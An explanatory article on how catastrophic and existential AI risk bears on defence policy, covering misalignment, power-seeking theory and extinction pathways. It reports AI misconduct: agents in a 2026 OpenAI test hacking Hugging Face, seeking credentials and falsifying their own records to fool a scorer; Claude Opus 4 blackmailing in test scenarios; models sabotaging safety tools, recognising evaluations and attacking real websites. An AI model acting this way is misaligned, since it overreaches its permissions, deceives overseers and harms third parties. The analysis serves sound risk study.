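# How catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI bears on military and defence policy

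## What existential risk from AI means, and why it reaches defence ministries

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. Mathematicians raised versions of the idea in the first decades of computing, and the heads of several leading AI companies have since endorsed it. The people who take it most seriously worry more about a highly capable system whose behaviour its makers cannot correct, perhaps one meant for office work or research, than about armed robots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, some experts regard extinction as a plausible outcome, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Defence ministries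 have a stake whichever side is right, because they buy the technology and compete with other states over it.

### The terms

Discussions of existential risk usually start from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was one of his candidates. A world war with conventional weapons did not qualify, however many people it killed, because humanity could eventually recover. A global catastrophic risk is a danger of very great harm across the world from which recovery is still possible.

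The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, limiting it to outcomes that would result in human extinction. It classes anything else that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide as global catastrophic risk. A future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines is therefore an existential risk by Bostrom's definition but a global catastrophic risk under the statute. Writers on AI mostly follow Bostrom. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), for example, counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

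Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, considers AI that equals the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people now perform. A fair example would be a single system that could replace a competent lawyer, a programmer and an intelligence analyst without being redesigned for each job. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In Bostrom's illustration, which is a caricature, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem follows its instructions by turning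 all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. "Goal" here means what the system's behaviour reliably tends towards, and implies neither consciousness nor malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned.

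Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its operators cannot find, so that switching off the original would not stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and names three conditions for them: sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Of these, a defence ministry has most say over the deployment, because it decides how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it is allowed to do.

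Definitions of loss of control vary too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which ends in extinction. They also found that American defence documents already use the phrase for other things, several of which involve an enemy: an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, the theft of information, mishaps in air combat, and interference with command and control. So an officer and an AI researcher can agree that loss of control is a grave danger while picturing different events.

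### Three sources of harm

Suppose a decision-support system, meaning software that advises commanders but leaves the decision to people, lists a column of refugees as an armoured convoy, and an officer approves a strike. The software may have misread poor imagery, an error that killed people because the officer acted on it. Or an intruder may have tampered with the system to get the refugees killed, which is misuse.

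A less familiar possibility is that training rewarded the software whenever staff approved its suggestions, so it learned to present doubtful targets in whatever way won approval and to leave out contrary evidence. That would be misalignment, because the software would be doing well at what training had taught it, even though nobody wanted the result. The military setting is hypothetical, but the mechanism has some laboratory support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

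Shah and colleagues sort such cases by who, if anyone, is the adversary: the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and nobody in a mistake. They set mistakes aside because they think testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes very rare and should do the same for AI. But one safeguard they list is to avoid deploying AI where the stakes are extreme. Armed forces work in such settings, so this argument applies poorly to them.

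Leaving the decision to a human does not remove the danger of error, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This tendency is known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The participants were annotating data rather than making military decisions, and the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task and on who is accountable for the result. The experiment is therefore a reason to test for the bias among military staff, but it does not show how large the effect would be there.

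Defence policy needs a broader definition of misuse than AI companies usually give. Shah and colleagues define it as a user causing harm against the developer's wishes. That covers a hacker who uses a company's model, but not a government that commissions an AI system for mass repression, where the harm is just as deliberate but the developer and user want the same thing. Efforts to fix misalignment may also make misuse more likely. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other approaches could in principle avoid the tradeoff. The tradeoff is awkward for armed forces, which would want suppliers to provide dependably obedient systems.

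A single event could combine these sources. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system recruiting a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. They also list structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly treat competition as a separate category. In defence, rivalry is perhaps better understood as a pressure that makes errors, misuse and misalignment all more likely, for instance by shortening the time for testing.

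### Why defence planners look for an adversary

Defence planning usually starts with threat assessment, in which analysts judge what other states and armed groups can do and what they intend. In capability planning, planners turn those judgements into scenarios and use the scenarios to decide which forces and equipment to pay for. Doctrine is the agreed account of how the forces will fight. Before equipment enters service, testers check it against its specification, often with a team playing the enemy. In arms control, states agree to limit their weapons and find ways to check compliance.

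Most of this work assumes an opponent who wants something. Deterrence requires an opponent with something to lose, and a treaty requires another party to agree to it. A misaligned AI system from a domestic contractor provides neither. Intelligence agencies have no foreign government to watch, and the ministry may itself have paid for the system. Testing is also harder because an AI system, unlike a missile, may behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments they have changed their behaviour as a result.

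A recent American statute treats dangers from the military's own AI as a matter of procurement and governance, separate from the threats posed by adversaries. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, orders the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to form a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, up to and including AGI. The section does not define AGI. The committee's threat analysis covers the use of advanced AI by adversaries of the United States. Dangers from the Pentagon's own systems come under adoption and oversight, where Congress asked for guardrails against misuse and ways for people to override the AI.

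The misfit is only partial, because armed forces have long dealt with dangers that involve no foreign enemy. Engineers design nuclear weapons against accidental detonation, and counter-intelligence officers look for trusted colleagues who have changed sides. Shah and colleagues borrow from that kind of security work when they propose treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. Armed forces have not previously had to guard against an insider that is itself a piece of equipment, perhaps running in thousands of copies.

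### Where the risk meets defence policy

AI risk reaches defence ministries most directly through purchasing. Armed forces buy and deploy frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and any misalignment in a commercial model comes with the purchase. A model that causes minor problems in an office could do far more damage with access to military networks. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the US government increasingly prioritises AI in warfighting, and Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to study the effects of integrating general-purpose AI into its networks. Stix and colleagues class the military as a high-stakes setting and advise giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires.

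Military rivalry also affects how fast companies and governments develop AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it thinks the technology is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such competition could lead states to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them, even though nobody gains.

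The same belief gives states a reason to fight. On the dominance view described by Amadori and colleagues, the leading state could use its advantage to shut down all other AI programmes by threat or force. Some proponents of this view expect rivals to attempt sabotage before that happens. Congress has taken at least the threat of sabotage seriously. Lawfare reports that the act containing Section 1535 also tasks the National Security Agency with guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states. A war over AI could be a global catastrophe even if the sceptics are right that people will keep control of the technology. The danger of such a war depends on governments believing that AI will be decisive. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but is not decisive, because it does not let one state prevail over all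 others.

Finally, a government facing an AI emergency might call on its armed forces for help, as governments do in other disasters. The U.S. Code already lays some of the legal groundwork by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with representatives of the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among many others, and to report to the armed services committees of both houses. The law's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, but they do not name AI. Stix and colleagues recommend preparing emergency plans that governments can put into effect easily.

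### How the idea entered security policy

One of the earliest detailed warnings about AI concerned nuclear war. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, expected learning machines to direct the "pushing of the button". He observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that such a machine could not learn from experience, because enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped humanity out already. It would have to learn from war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, a problem now called misalignment, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" at the expense of national survival. It might also work too fast for its operators to realise in time that they should turn it off.

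Others came to the worry without considering weapons. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, his wartime code-breaking colleague, was more hopeful. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Yet in a 1965 passage, reproduced in a book excerpted on Bookmate, he reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and would be the last invention people need to make "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

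Half a century later, AI researchers made their best-known intervention in military policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The signatories opposed an AI arms race because they feared that such weapons would become cheap and plentiful, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They did not mention superintelligence, extinction or machines escaping control, and the weapons they feared would have worked as designed. One aim of the letter, according to Communications of the ACM (2015), was to help along the United Nations talks on these weapons. Some signatories were also involved in the study of existential risk. CSER's *Researchers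 Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists among them two founders of that Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and its adviser Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher.

Congress defined existential and global catastrophic risk in the defence authorisation act it passed in December 2022. Five months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* tied the idea firmly to AI. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Russell again, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, AI professors from Chinese universities, and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign.

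Critics objected that the companies stood to gain from making their products seem more powerful than they were. Some, including one from Human Rights Watch, which had helped found the international campaign against autonomous weapons, argued that speculation about the future distracted from harms already known. The supporters had kept the statement to a single sentence to make fears about advanced AI easier to voice, so it did not explain how an AI system that had no weapon and was not controlled by an enemy might endanger everyone.

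## Why misaligned goals could be dangerous in systems with no military purpose

The usual explanation treats the danger as a by-product of competence. An AI system that plans well will look for whatever helps its plans along, and access, money and continued operation help with almost any plan. If its goal differs from what people want and they try to correct it, the system has a reason to get in their way. This applies as much to software that schedules deliveries as to software that guides missiles. The argument has four premises:

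1. People will build highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.
2. Training may give some of these agents goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Many different goals favour acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.
4. A capable enough agent could succeed even if people resisted.

Someone could accept the first three and still expect no catastrophe, because a misaligned agent might, for example, accumulate computing power but lose it as soon as somebody noticed.

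### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) put numbers on this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to work out how power over people would affect those plans. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true.

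| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, for instance causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
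| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He called the original figure "highly-unstable". The total would rise to almost 12 per cent if both of the 40 per cent entries were 60, and fall to about 0.3 per cent if both were 10. Most of the disagreement is about those two entries, which concern how hard alignment is and whether people would fail to contain the result. The claims about feasibility and incentives need less defence than they did in 2021, since companies now build and compete to sell agents that plan and act over long stretches.

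In Carlsmith's account, many separate failures could add up to a catastrophe. His argument does not assume an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, or a single machine that comes to dominate the world. The failures would differ from ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, because he argues that the AI systems would actively resist efforts to correct them.

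### Where unintended goals might come from

Developers train a modern AI model by scoring its behaviour and strengthening whatever scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. The model can therefore end up with any tendency that scored well, as the coin-collecting agent did. Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, is more troubling. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study of reward hacking that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. The study used the real coding exercises on which Anthropic trains its commercial models. An experimental model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. The researchers traced this behaviour to reward hacking, which suggests that learning to cheat on exercises can lead to broader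 misbehaviour.

Models can also pick up tendencies from the text they are trained on. In 2025 tests set in a simulated company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of scenarios, The Jerusalem Post reports. In one run, the model found emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company later concluded that the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says that newer models no longer do this.

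Researchers build such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised the same doubt about a test in which Claude kept warning about a safety problem after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive had told it to stop. That case is also hard to classify, because Anthropic wants its models both to do the right thing and to be controllable, and in this test those aims conflicted. A defence ministry would face the same conflict with any system that had learned to put its own judgement of right and wrong above an order.

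### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources unless its designers took special care, because each of these would help it win more games.

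Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system need not have humane aims. He also listed some things that would help with nearly any aim: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's present goals is the least obvious of these and perhaps the most important for control. A system that aims to maximise a factory's output can predict that the factory will produce less if engineers give the system a different aim, so its current goal gives it a reason to avoid being corrected.

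In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this concern confuses machines with animals. Natural selection gave animals an urge to survive and dominate, they wrote, but engineers have no need to build one into a machine. Proponents of the concern agree, but argue that a machine could have a reason to preserve itself without such an urge. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, even if it does not fear death, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. LeCun replied that designers would have to be foolish to leave out safeguards against this. The remaining dispute is over whether engineers can specify safeguards that hold in situations they did not foresee.

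LeCun and Zador wrote before companies trained their leading models on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing is full of characters who want to live, so a model can acquire something like a survival drive by imitation, which could explain the blackmail seen in tests. But if Anthropic has removed that behaviour, as it says, that is some evidence for LeCun's confidence in engineers.

A more careful objection is that power could be useful to an agent without the agent seeking it. Bostrom's thesis concerns things that "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this does not establish that agents will pursue those things, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with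 it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI agent with several goals might hold back in the same way. To argue that power-seeking would end in catastrophe, proponents have to show that some agents would care so little about the consequences for people that nothing else they valued would restrain them.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats the dispute mathematically. It studies idealised agents that always act optimally for a given reward function, a rule that assigns a score to every state the agent can be in.

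In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork where one path leads to shutdown and the other leads to a hub, from which it can reach any of three other end states. The agent stays in whichever end state it enters and cares only about its long-run average score, so only the end state's score matters. If the scores of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Shutdown is therefore best one time in four, and the agent heads for the hub the other three times. The agent was not given a goal of surviving, but it usually avoids shutdown because more of the possible goals are better satisfied elsewhere.

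The proof does not depend on random draws. Any four different scores can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 18 of these the highest score lies behind the hub, and in six it belongs to shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for larger environments, provided that the larger set of long-run outcomes contains a matching copy of the smaller one. With 999 end states behind the hub, shutdown would be best in only one of every thousand assignments. In the video game Pac-Man, where being caught leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal scoring.

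"Power" here means roughly the score an agent could achieve from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If scores in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in shutdown averages 0.5, while an agent at the hub can pick the best of three and averages 0.75. The result also depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cared only about its next score would be as likely to choose shutdown as the hub, if the hub's own score came from the same distribution.

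None of this shows that a real AI system will seek power, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The results cover agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe, whereas trained systems rarely act optimally and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining more options is a detour that most goals do not reward. The four-state example contains no people, so an agent that moves to the hub takes nothing from anyone. They say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense would disempower others.

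The largest gap is that designers do not choose goals at random. The count of 18 assignments against six applies to a trained system only if training is about equally likely to produce each assignment, and companies work hard to make sure it is not. Thorstad calls this weakness designer neutrality and thinks the theorem shows at most that designers must apply some judgement. Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that it may be hard to specify a goal that does not encourage bad power-seeking, and the example suggests why. If the designer gives shutdown the highest score, the agent shuts itself down at once and does no work, but if shutdown has a lower score, the agent avoids it. A useful machine has to keep working until someone tells it to stop and then comply, and no fixed score for shutdown will produce that behaviour.

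*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later relaxed some of the assumptions and extended the result to many suboptimal ways of making decisions. This version applies to systems that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the system's goal. Turner now criticises the original paper for mistakenly treating the reward used in training as the trained agent's goal. Breeding shapes a dog without making it aim at being bred, and reward shapes an agent in much the same way. By 2024 he had also become less pessimistic about alignment generally. The theorem is probably best read as a response to the claim that only a human-like instinct could make a machine avoid shutdown. It provides little evidence about how likely a trained system is to do so.

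### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's developers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened next. The three investigators, two of whom came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

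OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Some agents with impossible tasks found traces of others in a shared system and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they did not use this method because they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the cheat would have worked.

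The agents spent the following days trying to deceive or tamper with a check that did not exist. They looked for records of other test runs to find out how the scorer worked, which led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and some gained control of its servers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have been seeking information about the scorer more than answers to their tasks. OpenAI's own analysis also points to the pressure of difficult tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 per cent.

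This fits the premise about unintended goals well, because OpenAI wanted to measure a skill while the agents pursued a passing score by any route they could find. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent soon took part. This is relevant to one of Thorstad's objections, that an advanced system may well understand why it is wrong to harm people. These agents had some such understanding, but it restrained very few of them, though at least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

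The evidence on whether AI agents seek resources and avoid shutdown is mixed. The agents sought passwords, administrator rights, outside computing power and one another's help, none of which their tasks called for. This is close to what Omohundro predicted. But they did not protect their own continued operation. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others, especially those with little of their budget left, to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. When a large share of the agents stopped on 12 July, including the attack's main coordinators, activity declined. Instrumental convergence is consistent with this behaviour, since survival matters only as far as it serves the goal and these agents had adopted a shared one. But because the theory is consistent with agents either preserving or sacrificing themselves,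 neither is strong evidence for it, and the episode is a reason not to treat shutdown avoidance as a law.

The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found that they had succeeded in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts examined, always on a small scale. Where agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer and not the human reviewers, although the reviewers were reading the same records.

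OpenAI limited the investigation to a fixed period and seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved, and they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, including a model that had taken part in the incident. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Some LessWrong forum commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* refused to call the investigation independent. One blamed the test itself, because impossible tasks are well known to provoke cheating and an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken in the intended way. That is a fair point about how often to expect such behaviour, but it gives defence planners little reassurance,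 because people in real operations also set tasks that turn out to be impossible.

One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months before, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months leading agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, although she concedes that the agents in this incident were not trying very hard to escape human notice. A commenter wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for a system that was trying very hard to finish its task. The two views are close, because the argument from instrumental convergence requires only that a system pursue a task too hard. They differ mainly over how far such behaviour will grow.

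### Unintended actions at Anthropic

The incidents Anthropic disclosed are more varied, and several are better described as errors. On 9 October 2026 the company reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing that included a police tip form, and wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

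The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, found no sign that the tip had diverted police resources. Nothing suggests that the model was seeking power or had any stake in the case. It was producing a plausible example of how a person might use the page, as Anthropic had asked, but its instructions were incomplete. Other behaviour in the same report is closer to what the misalignment argument describes. When other people's rules obstructed legitimate tasks, models exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that a site offered only for a fee.

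Anthropic has also disclosed four break-ins or attacks on real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was real, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first search missed the earliest case, which dates from January 2026. If the models believed what they had been told, the main fault was human, but it is not always possible to be sure what a model believed. After a similar incident in its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of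 OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness, which includes a model knowing whether it is in training or in use, as a precondition for the dangerous kind of power-seeking. The Anthropic cases suggest that models can often recognise a test but can also mistake the real world for one. A model that makes this mistake is less able to carry out a long deception, but it may still do serious damage by accident. Armed forces that train AI agents in exercises before connecting them to operational networks would need to know that the agents can tell an exercise from a real operation.

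### Whether people could stop a capable agent

The premise about human resistance has the least direct evidence. Proponents often compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls the analogy suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People also decide how to train AI systems and what to connect them to, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans developed.

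The Hugging Face incident does not settle whether AI agents could defeat people who were trying to stop them. The agents got surprisingly far, into another company's servers and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, but at first nobody was resisting because nobody had noticed them. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, though OpenAI has said that the intrusion into its own systems continued after that. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

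Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for expecting people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as organisations slowly learned to use them. They argue that people decide how much power a system gets, meaning how much it can change its surroundings, however capable it is. A company will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They argue that a system that followed instructions so literally that it would wreck the world to finish a task would fail long before it was given important decisions. They also expect ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring and access controls, to contain most of what goes wrong without anyone first solving alignment.

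Narayanan and Kapoor's account explains much of what happened in 2026. The models misbehaved in tests, the harm was limited, and the failures included misconfigured networks and missing checks that security engineers know how to fix. The account fits less well with how the OpenAI agents gained their power, since nobody granted it and they took it by finding passwords and security holes. Proponents of the misalignment argument can add that a system may behave well in unimportant settings because it recognises that they are unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this calls for better security and slower adoption, and does not make takeover likely. Much then depends on whether organisations wait for proof of reliability. Competition can make them less patient, which is a particular concern for armed forces because they compete almost by definition.

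### Catastrophe without a scheming machine

Some critics think the argument puts too much weight on agency. Carlsmith's systems have to make their own plans and understand how power would help them. A system that did neither could still contribute to a catastrophe if people did both themselves. An intelligence agency, for example, might have a model that is very good at breaking into computers and influencing opinion but never acts unless told to. Its staff could choose the targets, decide when to strike and use the results to entrench a government for good. For everyone outside that government, the outcome might be as permanent as a machine takeover. People could also cause a disaster by acting on bad output from a system that has no aims.

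Proponents do not deny this, and Carlsmith presents his argument as one worry among several. The objection weakens the common assumption that AI cannot cause a catastrophe until it has strategies of its own, since systems may well become capable before they can plan independently. It also affects which precautions are worth taking, because better alignment would not prevent deliberate misuse, and limits on who may use a system would not stop it from acting against everyone's instructions. In either case, the scale of the harm would depend on what the system could access.

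## How an AI system could cause mass harm, and what military access adds

A hostile AI system, or a person using one, could kill on a global scale only with some physical means of reaching billions of people who live far apart and would try to protect themselves. In its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American research organisation RAND judged human extinction very difficult to bring about, though not impossible. Armed forces already own much of what an AI system or its user would lack for such an attempt.

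### RAND's study of extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes how his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician approached the question. Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a collapse that left a few thousand survivors would not have qualified.

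Nuclear weapons did not meet that standard. The nine nuclear-armed states hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and the team expected survivors even if an AI system fired all of them. People are too numerous and dispersed, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. This finding covers only extinction, and a nuclear war that began through an AI error or deception could still kill an enormous number of people.

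An engineered pandemic came closer to being an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI attacker would therefore need human helpers or capable robots to reach communities that had deliberately cut themselves off, while the workers who keep power stations and data centres running were dying. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and would not rule it out, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

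The third route was deliberate climate alteration. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. An attacker would have to organise their manufacture on a very large scale and hide both the purpose and the effects from international monitors. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

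Across the three routes, RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the relevant physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The attempt would fail without all four. Vermeer grants that somebody might build a system that had them, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger, and prefers measures that would be worth taking anyway, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases, monitoring for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

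RAND's condition that a system must have extinction as an objective fits awkwardly with the argument from misalignment, in which a system harms people because they are in its way. A system could still meet the condition by deciding to kill everyone as a means to some other end, but the condition excludes extinction by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophe needs no intention to harm and could come from organisational failure or from competitors deploying systems too soon. The paper also covers more outcomes than RAND did, since it counts irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment along with extinction, and an accident could cause either of these more easily than extinction.

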